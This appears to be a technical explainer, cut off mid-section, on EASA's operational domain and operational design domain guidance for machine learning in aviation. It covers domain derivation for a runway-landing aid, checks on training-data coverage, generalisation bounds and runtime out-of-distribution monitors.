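# EASA's operational design domain for machine learning in aviation

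## What does EASA require a developer to define, and at which level?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aviation safety in the EU. It certifies aircraft and their equipment, drafts the rules for airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes ways for companies to show that they comply. EASA calls a company seeking approval the applicant.

In development assurance for conventional software, the applicant writes requirements for the aircraft, breaks them down into requirements for each system and each piece of software, and shows that the code meets them. Machine learning disrupts the last step. A neural network that finds runways in camera images learns its behaviour from example images, and nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes a grey strip a runway. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, acknowledged that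 such behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

EASA asks a developer to state the conditions in which the network should work, such as the weather, the kind of runway and the sharpness of the image. The developer does this once for the whole system, in the operational domain (OD), and again in more detail for the part that contains the network, in the operational design domain (ODD). According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency now calls the pair a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output back to a rule can at least check whether the network produced it under the declared conditions.

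### Two domains for two levels

EASA's current definitions come from its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, usually known as Issue 2. The paper uses "AI-based system" for the whole system that performs a function in operation. Much of that system may be conventional, such as a camera, a display or hand-written software, but it contains at least one AI/ML constituent. A constituent is a bounded group of hardware and software items, at least one of which holds a machine-learning model. The group also includes the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

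EASA extends development assurance for the constituent with a new process called learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the constituent meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that the model works on inputs that were not in its training data.

Developers define the OD for the system as a whole, stating the operating conditions for which they design it to function as intended. They refine the OD into an ODD for the constituent, which lists operating parameters, such as visibility or image brightness, and gives each a range. According to Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, the ODD must also contain the parameters' distributions, meaning how often each value occurs.

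EASA gives separate reasons for the OD and the ODD. Aviation engineers already record the conditions under which a product should work, but less formally than machine learning requires, and the OD formalizes that practice. The ODD is needed because system-level detail is too coarse for the people who design the model. A pilot can use an instruction like "daytime, good weather", but a data team can't work out from it which images to collect. EASA wants the ODD to guide the selection of data during learning and the monitoring of data in operation, so a gap in the ODD affects both.

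Readers who come from self-driving cars should watch the names. Carmakers use "ODD" for the system-level statement, the one that EASA calls the OD.

### Legal standing

EASA words the numbered objectives in its concept papers as things an applicant "should" do, so "require" is slightly too strong. In the forewords of both finished issues, the agency warns that the text is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Issue 1, published in December 2021, covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person who still takes every decision. Issue 2 added Level 2, where the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. The guidance can still matter a good deal to a project, because EASA may invoke it through a Certification Review Item, a document for settling an open point in one certification.

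Issue 2 covers only models that the developer freezes before approval, not models that go on learning in service. For supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), EASA will at first accept only constituents with no items at the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne equipment. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, the highest level it will accept is lower still.

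The two domains are more prominent in Issue 2, which has a section devoted to them, than in Issue 1, whose table of contents lists no section on either. Requirements and architecture management, the step in which Issue 2 places the ODD, runs from page 36 to page 37 in Issue 1 and takes up about seven pages in Issue 2.

EASA is slowly developing binding rules. When it published Issue 2, it announced that a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, would turn the guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. The first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that governs high-risk systems. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial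 intelligence in aviation* (2025) described it as planned for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning over explicit knowledge), and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent. On 5 December 2026, EASA's consultation page listed only the proposed version, so Issue 2 remains the latest finished text.

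The draft appears to keep the split between the two levels. mefby describes an OD at system level and a finer-grained ODD at the level of the AI, as in Issue 2. In its September conference paper on the proposed rule and draft guidance, EASA likewise asks for evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". A one-line summary is not enough to establish the exact wording of a future rule.

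### Deriving the domains for a landing aid

One of the use cases in Issue 2, the Visual Landing System of the company Daedalean, can illustrate the derivation. The system's only external sensor, a high-resolution camera, films the ground ahead of a small general-aviation aircraft. The system recognises and tracks runways, and the pilot either selects one or relies on one chosen in advance from the flight plan. During the final descent, the system shows how far the aircraft has strayed, sideways and vertically, from the intended glide slope. A radio-based instrument landing system gives the pilot similar information but needs equipment on the ground.

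The applicant starts with the users and their tasks. Under EASA's objective CO-04, it writes a concept of operations (ConOps) that describes who uses the system, for which tasks, in which scenarios and within which limits, and how the work is divided between person and machine. The OD is part of this document. For the landing aid, the OD includes hard-surface runways, daytime, and visual meteorological conditions (weather good enough to fly by sight). EASA also wants the scenarios to include cases in which the system does not perform as expected.

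The next objective, CO-06, calls for a functional analysis. The applicant divides the system's job into functions, then into smaller ones, and assigns each to a piece of hardware or software. EASA's breakdown of the landing aid has 22 low-level functions, from capturing the image to receiving electrical power. The neural network performs only two of them, finding the runway's position in an image and computing the runway's geometry from a cropped image. This analysis settles where the constituent begins and ends, and without it an ODD would have nothing definite to describe.

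Under objective DA-02, the applicant then captures the constituent's own requirements for safety, information security, function, interfaces and operation. The operational requirements include monitoring the ODD and detecting inputs unlike the training data, so the applicant has to plan for operation outside the ODD while still defining it.

Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to the corresponding parameters of the OD "when applicable". This qualifier allows the ODD to include parameters that have no counterpart in the OD. EASA's examples include a camera's brightness range, its contrast range and the blur caused by vibration. A pilot would be unlikely to include these in a description of the flight, but they affect what the network receives. A less obvious example appears in the landing aid's function list, where the second stage works on a crop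 "assumed to contain a runway". That assumption is a condition on the constituent's input, and it fails if the first stage crops, for example, a stretch of motorway instead.

The following table sketches how the two domains might look. The runway surface and the daytime limit come from EASA's use case, but all the numbers are invented.

| Condition | OD (landing system) | ODD (constituent) |
|---|---|---|
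| Runway surface | Hard | Hard |
| Light | Daytime | Sun at least 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | 8 km or more |
| Approach angle | 2.5° to 3.5° | 2° to 4.5° |
| Distance to runway | Up to 6 km | Up to 6 km, and at most half the visibility |
| Image brightness (scale 0–255) | No entry | 40 to 220 |
| Blur from vibration | No entry | Up to 2 pixels |

In the visibility row, the ODD range is narrower than the OD range, which is the usual relation. EASA allows this so that the developer can confine the design to the region where the model meets its requirements, and gives stricter weather limits as an example. For the approach angle, the ODD range extends beyond the OD range. EASA exceptionally allows this for one or a few parameters, to improve the model's performance on them. If the training images stopped at 3.5°, an aircraft descending at exactly 3.5° would be at the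 edge of the training data. Including images up to 4.5° puts that aircraft well inside it. The wider range does not permit steeper approaches, since the OD still governs the system.

The distance row contains a dependent range. EASA expects both domains to record cases where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. Here, with visibility *v* and distance *d* in kilometres, the condition is *d* ≤ min(6, *v*/2). The network may operate at distances up to 4 km when visibility is 8 km, and up to the full 6 km only when visibility is at least 12 km. Without such conditions, an ODD includes every combination of individually permitted values. Dependencies exclude some of these combinations. For example, a distance of 5.5 km and a visibility of 10 km are each permitted, but the combination is outside the ODD.

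EASA describes this work as iterative and suggests that the developer could stop once the model or the constituent reaches certain performance requirements. Along the way, the developer should define what counts as normal data, an edge case, a corner case and a combination that cannot occur, and should decide how to handle outliers. In parallel, it writes the quality requirements for its data sets.

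### Review, and the way back up

In the example, the developer moved the visibility limit to 8 km because tests showed that the network fell short in haze, not because anyone had asked for that limit. An ODD drawn this way partly records what the model happens to do well, and a developer under pressure could keep narrowing it until every test passed.

EASA has two safeguards against this. The first is objective DA-07, under which the applicant validates the requirements. For the ODD, EASA anticipates a review by experts in the constituent's development and in the integration of the affected system. They check whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, and whether the domains match the constituent's intended function. They also review conditions defined by meaning rather than measurement, such as a type of weather or a period of the year. The experts can check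 the list of parameters only against their own experience, because they have no complete list to compare it with.

The other safeguard covers derived requirements, which emerge during development and cannot always be traced to a higher-level requirement. EASA counts the requirements that come out of DA-03 among their sources, and the brightness range is an example. The developer may make the ODD smaller, but it has to tell the people who specified the larger OD. Under DA-08, the applicant documents that it has passed all derived requirements back to the system's engineers and to the safety assessment. Under DA-09, it documents that it has validated them and determined their effect on the system and the safety assessment.

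The developer then has to deal with the gap between the OD and the ODD. On a day with 6 km visibility, the aircraft in the example is inside the OD but outside the ODD, so the pilot can rightly expect guidance from the system even though the network was never meant to provide it in those conditions. The same is true in the cut-off corner, where the aircraft is 5.5 km from the runway with 10 km visibility.

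Outside the OD, EASA accepts that the system cannot fulfil its intended function, and asks for monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe. Outside the ODD but still inside the OD, it expects functions with which the constituent can "continue to deliver the intended behaviour". That standard is demanding for a landing aid with a single external sensor, because nothing else on board can detect the runway. The function list does include deciding whether to enable the output and signalling when the pilot should abandon the landing. Whether a blank display counts as intended behaviour depends on what the ConOps describes. It probably can if the pilot is flying by sight and uses the guidance as extra information. The reports behind the use case also discuss coupling the system to an autopilot, where a blank display would be much harder to defend. An applicant who cannot meet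 the standard can reduce the OD to 8 km, but the system would then be usable on fewer days.

### Objectives without a method

None of these objectives specifies how a developer should find the parameters. This is the central complaint of Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They argue that EASA sets out what an applicant must achieve but offers little help in translating operational assumptions about a system into a specification for its constituent, and prescribes neither tools nor processes.

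The DLR group's proposal closely follows EASA's order, but adds a common format and has each step produce a document that the next one uses. First, the developer writes the ConOps according to an international standard for requirements engineering, and includes scenarios in which the system has left its design conditions, to show its fallback measures. Second, the developer specifies the OD as a table in a fixed format. Third, a functional breakdown identifies the constituents. Fourth, the developer uses these three documents to derive the ODD, also a table, with ranges and distributions. Fifth, the ODD informs the constituent's architecture, especially the choice of input features.

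They tried the method on PYCASX, an airborne collision avoidance system. The related system ACAS X uses a large body of precalculated data to advise pilots how to escape a mid-air collision. The data are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware, so engineers have proposed replacing them with smaller neural networks. Networks alone lose some of the information, so a hybrid design called Safety Net combines them with a means of keeping the compressed data correct. For PYCASX, the method produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use.

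This result is encouraging but modest. Extra detail helps only if it is the right detail, and comparing specifications cannot show that a network built to the finer one is safer. The case is also an easy one, because the network replaces a precalculated table whose domain was defined when the table was computed. A network that processes camera images of the countryside has no such predefined domain. The DLR group notes that its method meets only a subset of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case.

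EASA leaves the method to industry, stating in Issue 2 that the definition of ODD parameters "should be the outcome of relevant industry standards". Aviation has long relied on such standards for developing aircraft systems and software. A joint working group of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is developing the relevant standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It will set out a process for certifying and approving AI in safety-related aeronautical products. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected its first publication within the year.

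*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes dimensions for capturing ODD parameters and classifies the kinds of data a system may encounter in operation by their consequences for the whole system. An applicant without a published standard to cite has to assemble its parameter list from work like this and defend it to EASA on each project.

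## How are training and test data checked against the operational design domain?

Once the applicant has listed the ODD's parameters and ranges, a data team can work out which images to collect. In Issue 2, EASA sets four objectives for this work, the first of which applies while the applicant is still defining the ODD. Under DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements (DQRs). These state how accurate and detailed the data must be, how annotators should label the data, and how the team will trace and protect the data at every stage from collection to use. They also state how complete and representative the data must be, and how independent the data sets must be from one another.

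Under DM-01, the applicant finds sources and collects data "in accordance with the defined ODD". If there are too few real recordings, the applicant may rotate, flip or crop existing images, or add synthetic ones. Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into three sets. The developer fits the model to the training set, uses the validation set to compare versions of the model, and saves the test set for the end. EASA would ideally like the test set to contain real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope.

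DM-07 calls for verification against the DQRs throughout. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. That rule alone would do little for the landing aid, because its camera films many nearly identical frames during one approach, and a developer could train on one frame and test on the next without breaking the rule. EASA's definition of independence also requires "a certain level of statistical independence", so a careful developer would keep all the frames from one approach, or better, one airport, in the same set. If the developer changes the data or the training because of poor test results, EASA warns that a new test set may be necessary.

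EASA did not mention any change to these objectives when it announced NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still lists controls for data "collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness".

### Ordinary, extreme and wrong data

EASA uses the term nominal data for points inside the ODD that are neither extreme nor erroneous. Kaakai and colleagues explain the other categories of data using an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. Their hypothetical constituent operates during take-off, at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The example assumes that there are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level, so the model inside the constituent has a smaller ODD that starts at 0 feet.

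An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but an ordinary point for the constituent, whose altitude range extends below 0 feet. A corner case has two or more parameters at their limits. (The paper defines it as having "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case, but all its examples have two.) Some corner cases cannot occur. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet would need a runway at that altitude, and none exists, so this infeasible corner case lies outside the ODD.

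Inliers, which are wrong values that fall inside the ODD because of an error in data management, are harder to deal with. If someone records 20,000 feet as 2,000 feet, a point from far outside the take-off range looks like an ordinary take-off, and no range check will find it. The applicant's best chance of catching the error is to trace the value back to its source. EASA asks for that traceability under DM-07, along with proof that every operation on the data is reproducible.

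The categories came from work in the joint SAE and EUROCAE group, and the paper supports them with a worked example, not an experiment. Kaakai and colleagues left for later a formal account of whether the categories cover a whole ODD and a process for verifying that data cover it.

### Even coverage and realistic proportions

Completeness is how fully a data set covers the ODD, and representativeness is how closely its distribution matches that of the inputs in real use.

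To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bins, which turns the ODD into a grid of cells, and counting the data points in each cell. For the landing aid, an applicant might use 10 bins for distance to the runway, 8 for image brightness, 6 for visibility, 5 for approach angle and 3 for blur. The grid would then have 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 7,200 cells, and 100,000 images would average about 14 per cell. Dependencies between parameters rule out a few cells. The example ODD limits distance to half the visibility. If the visibility bins are 2 km wide and run from 8 to 20 km, the farthest distance bin (5.4 to 6 km) cannot occur with the lowest visibility bin (8 to 10 km), which eliminates 120 cells and leaves 7,080.

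In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried the grid method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots on climbing or descending to avoid a collision. They had 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier work and a grid of 192,000 cells. That averages about ten rows per cell, but the rows occupied only 6,455 cells, or 3.36%. Nobody had planned the earlier scenarios with coverage in mind, so the low percentage is weak evidence about VerticalCAS itself.

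They then removed cells that could not lead to a collision, such as those where the aircraft were already moving apart or were too far apart vertically to meet in the time left. This cut the grid by 60% to 76,416 cells, of which the data covered 2.62%. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

The researchers had already made a much larger cut, from about 55.3 million cells in the full grid to 192,000, by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the last advisory the system had issued. The fixed speed matches the scenarios they ran. Ignoring the last advisory is more debatable, because that advisory is a variable in their ODD and the system might behave well after one advisory and badly after another. They count a cell as covered once it contains a single point, and they acknowledge that this shows only that someone tested the region,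 not that the model behaves correctly there.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of cells in the grid. If the landing aid's applicant adds ten parameters with five bins each, the grid grows from 7,200 cells to about 70 billion. The applicant's 100,000 images could then cover at most one cell in 700,000.

Even with the small grid, completeness and representativeness conflict. Suppose visibility is between 8 and 10 km on 1% of approaches. A representative set of 100,000 images has 1,000 from these hazy approaches, too few to put one in each of the 1,080 hazy cells. An evenly spread set has about 15,000 hazy images. The applicant would need 1.5 million images to include that many in a representative set.

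EASA wants each of the three data sets to be checked for completeness and representativeness, but its wording leaves unclear which takes priority when they conflict. Issue 2 describes representative data as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently. In statistics, "uniformly" usually means that every value is equally likely. The words in brackets instead suggest the distribution met in service, as does EASA's glossary, which compares the data with the actual inputs of the intended application. But one of EASA's suggested completeness checks favours an even spread. The applicant uses principal component analysis to compress the data into two or three dimensions, plots them, then thins out clusters and fills gaps. Thinning out a cluster of ordinary clear-day approaches makes the data less like real flying.

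One compromise is to collect data evenly across the cells of the operational design domain, measure the error rate in each cell, and weight it by how often that cell occurs in service. The applicant then has to know those frequencies, and EASA considers getting reliable information about them one of the major difficulties.

### Comparing distributions

For a single measurable parameter, such as altitude, time of day or brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. A Z-test can compare averages, a chi-square test compares the number of images in each bin with the expected number, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 images and the usual 5% significance level, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points is enough to fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, though it may make no difference to a network. The applicant therefore needs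 to decide beforehand how large a mismatch it will tolerate. EASA also wants the applicant to set requirements for the technique before using it, so that they are not chosen to justify a result the applicant already has.

Testing parameters one at a time also misses combinations. A data set could have the right share of images with low sun and the right share with haze, but no image with both.

The ODD's parameters can't fully describe an image. Two photographs can match on distance, brightness, visibility and every other parameter, while one shows a runway among wheat fields and the other a runway beside a harbour. EASA acknowledges that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images", and suggests methods that work on the images directly. One is the distribution discriminator, from a 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, which is a function that takes a data set and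 returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The applicant checks that the probability is high for data sets known to be in-distribution and low for others. The check needs no labels, which saves work, but it does need good examples of out-of-distribution data. A discriminator that rejects night scenes and motorways may still wrongly accept a kind of countryside that was missing from those examples.

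To find out how well such methods work, EASA commissioned a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). According to EASA's slides, it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of 1.475 million euros. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried it out and published their findings in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). They tested methods first on toy data, then on larger familiar data sets, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

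The methods gave some insight into tables and images, but experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. The researchers had identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no tool they tested could isolate even a subset of them. They concluded that no method is enough on its own and that all of them need rigorous expert analysis. They advise using the ODD to specify the data before collection, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what the data lack.

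When EASA published Issue 2, two months before the final report, it expected criteria for how and when to use each method. The consortium offers a grid for selecting methods but describes it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so an applicant still has to justify the methods it chooses.

### What a test result guarantees

Under LM-04, the applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rate measured during development and the error rate expected in operation. A bound is a claim that this gap is smaller than a tolerance *ε*, with probability greater than 1 − *δ*.

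Some bounds need only the training data and a measure of the model's complexity. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of models can attach labels in every possible combination. For VC dimension *d* and *N* training samples, EASA prints this bound:

gap < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

With a VC dimension of 1 million and 10 million samples, ln(20) is about 3, the fraction is about 0.3, and the bound is about 0.55. A network that is wrong on 1% of its training images could therefore be wrong on 56% of images in operation without violating the guarantee. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require roughly 124 billion samples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. The MLEAP Consortium also found in the literature that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation,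 so a model with a lower bound can generalise worse.

EASA's alternative is to obtain a bound from the test set, without reference to the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality is the textbook example. For *n* independent test samples, each marked right or wrong, it gives

gap ≤ √[ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*)]

With 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, this bound is about 0.005, or one image in 200. It is useful and far easier to reach than the first bound, but it depends on the quality of the test set, so the earlier problems apply again.

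If the 100,000 images are frames from 500 approaches, and frames from the same approach add almost no new information, the effective sample is nearer 500 and the bound is about 0.07. The test data must also follow the operational distribution. With an evenly spread test set, the bound of 0.005 applies to operations in which 15% of approaches are hazy. Even with a realistic test set, it covers only the average error. If 1% of approaches are hazy, the network could fail on every hazy image and add just one percentage point to its overall error rate. For the 1,000 hazy images alone, the bound is about 0.05.

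### A public data set for runway detection

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through the steps from operating conditions to verified data for a landing system with the same basic stages as Daedalean's. They used LARD, an open data set of runway images that some of them had helped create. They described the approach as a cone, with distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent angles from 2.2° to 3.8°, and limits on the aircraft's sideways position and attitude. They could then derive from this geometry where a runway may appear in the image.

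They also sorted visible features by how far a detector should rely on them. Runway markings are fundamental, a control tower may help, and the colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. This partly addresses the problem of backgrounds, because a developer who cannot list every landscape can still test whether changing the landscape changes the detector's output.

The researchers found that the aircraft positions in the training set spanned the cone, but the set had few images in which the runway looks large, as it does just before landing. To check representativeness, they assumed that the test set faithfully represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. The distributions were similar for several features. This shows that the two sets resemble each other, but whether either resembles real flying depends on the assumption about the test set. Most of the difficulty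 lies in the synthetic images, and the researchers left it to future work to determine how well these represent real ones.

They also restricted the operational design domain to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made the restriction unnecessary.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) later found that only 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside an ODD based on the approach cone. A plot can show points throughout the cone without showing how many lie outside it. The successor data set, *LARD 2.0* (2026), has a tighter cone divided into segments and covers hundreds of airports with several runways. It labels runways as inside the ODD or inside an extended one, so developers can account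 for the difference when they score a detector.

### Deriving the ODD from the data

All of these checks assume that the ODD has already been written. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the ODD from recorded operations. They intend the method for complex settings where experts struggle to specify how the parameters interact.

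Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a local score, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition *x*, the method combines the local scores *α*ᵢ(*x*) into one:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*))

If two anchors give local scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developer chooses what share of valid conditions it is willing to exclude by mistake, then uses held-back recordings to set the threshold accordingly. If the developer has examples of conditions outside the ODD, the method shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until those examples score low enough.

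The researchers tested the method on vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchor points respectively. They already knew both ODDs, so they could check the results. More than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the permitted exclusion set at 10%, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

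The method was good at excluding holes. In a separate test with a forbidden region, the convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that encloses the data) wrongly accepted 54.7% of points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples from the region. The researchers did not test the method with mislabelled samples or with a shift between development and operation.

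An ODD derived in this way cannot be an independent check on the recordings behind it. The developer tunes the threshold so that about 90% of similar recordings fall inside the ODD, whatever they contain. If nobody flew in haze, the ODD does not include haze, and the data look complete. Christensen and colleagues point out that an unsafe condition stays inside the ODD if pilots often flew in it, and they present the method as a supplement to expert judgement. Their own test supports keeping the experts, since a separate specification of the horizontal system's domain revealed that the derived ODD was missing half of it.

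A developer could still freeze the derived ODD and check a new batch of recordings against it, or compare it with the experts' ODD. The developer needs more data for conditions that appear only in the experts' version, and an explanation for any that appear only in the recordings, since either the experts forgot them or the aircraft should not have been flying in them.

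## How can a system tell in operation that its inputs no longer match the design?

The data team chooses the landing aid's images during development, but in service the network receives everything the camera films, including conditions the developer excluded or never thought of. EASA therefore wants the system to monitor itself, and Issue 2 sets four objectives for this.

Under EXP-05, the applicant designs the system to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Under EXP-06, the system also monitors whether the outputs stay within the constituent's performance boundaries. In flight there is no correct answer to compare an output with, so for the landing aid this probably means a plausibility check, such as whether the runway's outline jumps sideways between two frames. The system also has to attach a level of confidence to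 its outputs (EXP-04) and monitor whether that level stays within a specified limit (EXP-07). Under EXP-08, the applicant makes sure that the recorded data include the results of all three kinds of monitoring.

DA-02 lists the detection of out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs separately from ODD monitoring, so monitoring the ODD alone meets only part of that objective.

EASA announced no change to these provisions with either NPA 2025-07 or Proposed Issue 03. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask how a company will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift" and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

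### Outliers, novelties and shifts

An outlier is an input outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. The example ODD allows an image brightness of 40 to 220, so a frame filmed towards a low sun with a brightness of 235 is an outlier, which the system can detect with a single comparison.

A novelty is an input that falls within every range listed in the ODD, but would fall outside if the ODD included a missing parameter. Suppose dead insects cover part of the lens, while brightness, blur and visibility are all normal. No range check can detect the insects, because the ODD has no parameter for a dirty lens.

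An OoD input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The example ODD permits a sun 6° above the horizon and a visibility of 9 km. If the data team never filmed the two together, a frame with both is OoD even though it falls within every range in the ODD. In this case the developer specified the condition correctly but collected no data for it.

Distribution shift is a change in the overall mix of inputs. Suppose the developer expected haze on 1% of approaches, but most of its customers fly in an industrial valley, where the figure is 20%. If the network is wrong on 1% of clear images and 10% of hazy ones, its average error rises from 1.09% to 2.8%, even though each image is of a familiar kind.

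The network can still give a correct output when an input is unusual in any of these ways. For example, an aircraft descending at 4.6° is just outside the example ODD, but the network will very likely still find the runway. The network can also fail on an ordinary image.

### Range checks and distribution checks

A system can check ranges on a single frame, but it needs many frames to detect a change in distribution. With *n* independent samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (at the 5% level) detects a change when the largest gap between the sampled and design cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36/√*n*. This threshold is about 0.136 for 100 samples and 0.043 for 1,000.

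At 30 frames a second, the landing aid's camera delivers 1,000 frames in 33 seconds, but they are far from independent. The sun hardly moves in that time, so all the frames have practically the same sun angle. If the monitor treated them as independent, practically every approach would fail the test. The monitor therefore has to count approaches rather than frames, and an aircraft that makes two approaches a day needs 50 days to supply 100.

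In the valley, the share of hazy approaches is 0.19 higher than expected, and the test would usually detect that within 100 approaches. It could easily miss a rise from 1% to 5%, a gap of only 0.04, even with 1,000 approaches. Counting hazy approaches directly works much better, because if the rate were still 1%, five or more in the first hundred would occur only about once in 300 times. But the developer then has to know in advance to count haze.

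EXP-05 in effect calls for two checks on different timescales. On board, the system can compare each frame with the ranges and estimate whether it resembles the training data. Comparing distributions has to wait until there are recordings from many flights, preferably from a whole fleet.

Even a range check requires a measurement of the parameter. Torens, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, point out that high-level conditions such as cloudiness may have no direct sensor. One remedy is to define such a condition by quantities that sensors can measure. Light rain, for example, can be defined by upper limits on droplet size and rain rate. This is harder for types of fog. A pilot can often see a runway from above through shallow ground fog but lose sight of it after descending into the fog, so a single visibility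 figure doesn't describe what the camera will record.

Developers can also use a stand-in, such as the time of day for the sun's elevation. Torens and Gupta (2025) give "10 am to 2 pm" as an example of a daytime limit, which a system can check with only a clock. But in Scandinavia in December, the sun can still be below the example ODD's 5° minimum at 10 am.

### How OoD detectors work and fail

An OoD detector typically reduces a frame to a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The kind that needs the least computation uses the network's own confidence. In a network that sorts images into classes, a final step called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the detector rejects the frame if the largest number is too low. This fails when the network gives a wrong class a high score. For example, a motorway may score high as "runway"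 because it looks much more like a runway than like any other class the network has learned. In a network that locates objects, the method also fails when the network misses the runway altogether, because it then draws no box and there is no confidence score to check.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, and the detector records where they usually lie for training images. For a feature vector *f*, with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* in the training data, the Mahalanobis distance *d* is given by

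*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An image with the values (2, 2) has a distance of about 2, while one with (2, −2) has a distance of about 9, because the features normally rise and fall together. A range check on each feature would treat the two images alike. The method fails when the features don't capture what is new. If a network responds only to painted markings, its features may be almost the same for a clear runway and for one with a snowplough parked on it.

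A third method is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. After training on images of ordinary landing approaches, it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as the alarm. But some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild, such as dense fog, which is nearly uniform grey and may produce only a small error. The method also raises false alarms, because a harmless but intricate townscape produces a large error.

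With an ensemble, the developer trains several networks, and the system treats disagreement between them as a warning. If the networks all learned from data with the same gap, they may agree on a wrong answer. Running several networks also multiplies the computing load, which is a real drawback on certified avionics hardware.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses the name "OoD monitor" only for methods that examine just the input. It classes methods that use the network's features or outputs as out-of-model-scope monitors, although researchers usually call these OoD detectors as well. The distinction helps someone investigating an alarm, because a monitor that uses the network's features may have responded to an unusual image or to an error the network made on an ordinary one.

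### A test on runway images

The same paper tested three monitors on the LARD runway images. The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all viewed from inside the approach cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

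The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. It could not check the weather, because the data set doesn't record it. The OoD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how disordered the pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The feature monitor stored the region of feature space that correct detections occupied in training, and rejected anything outside it.

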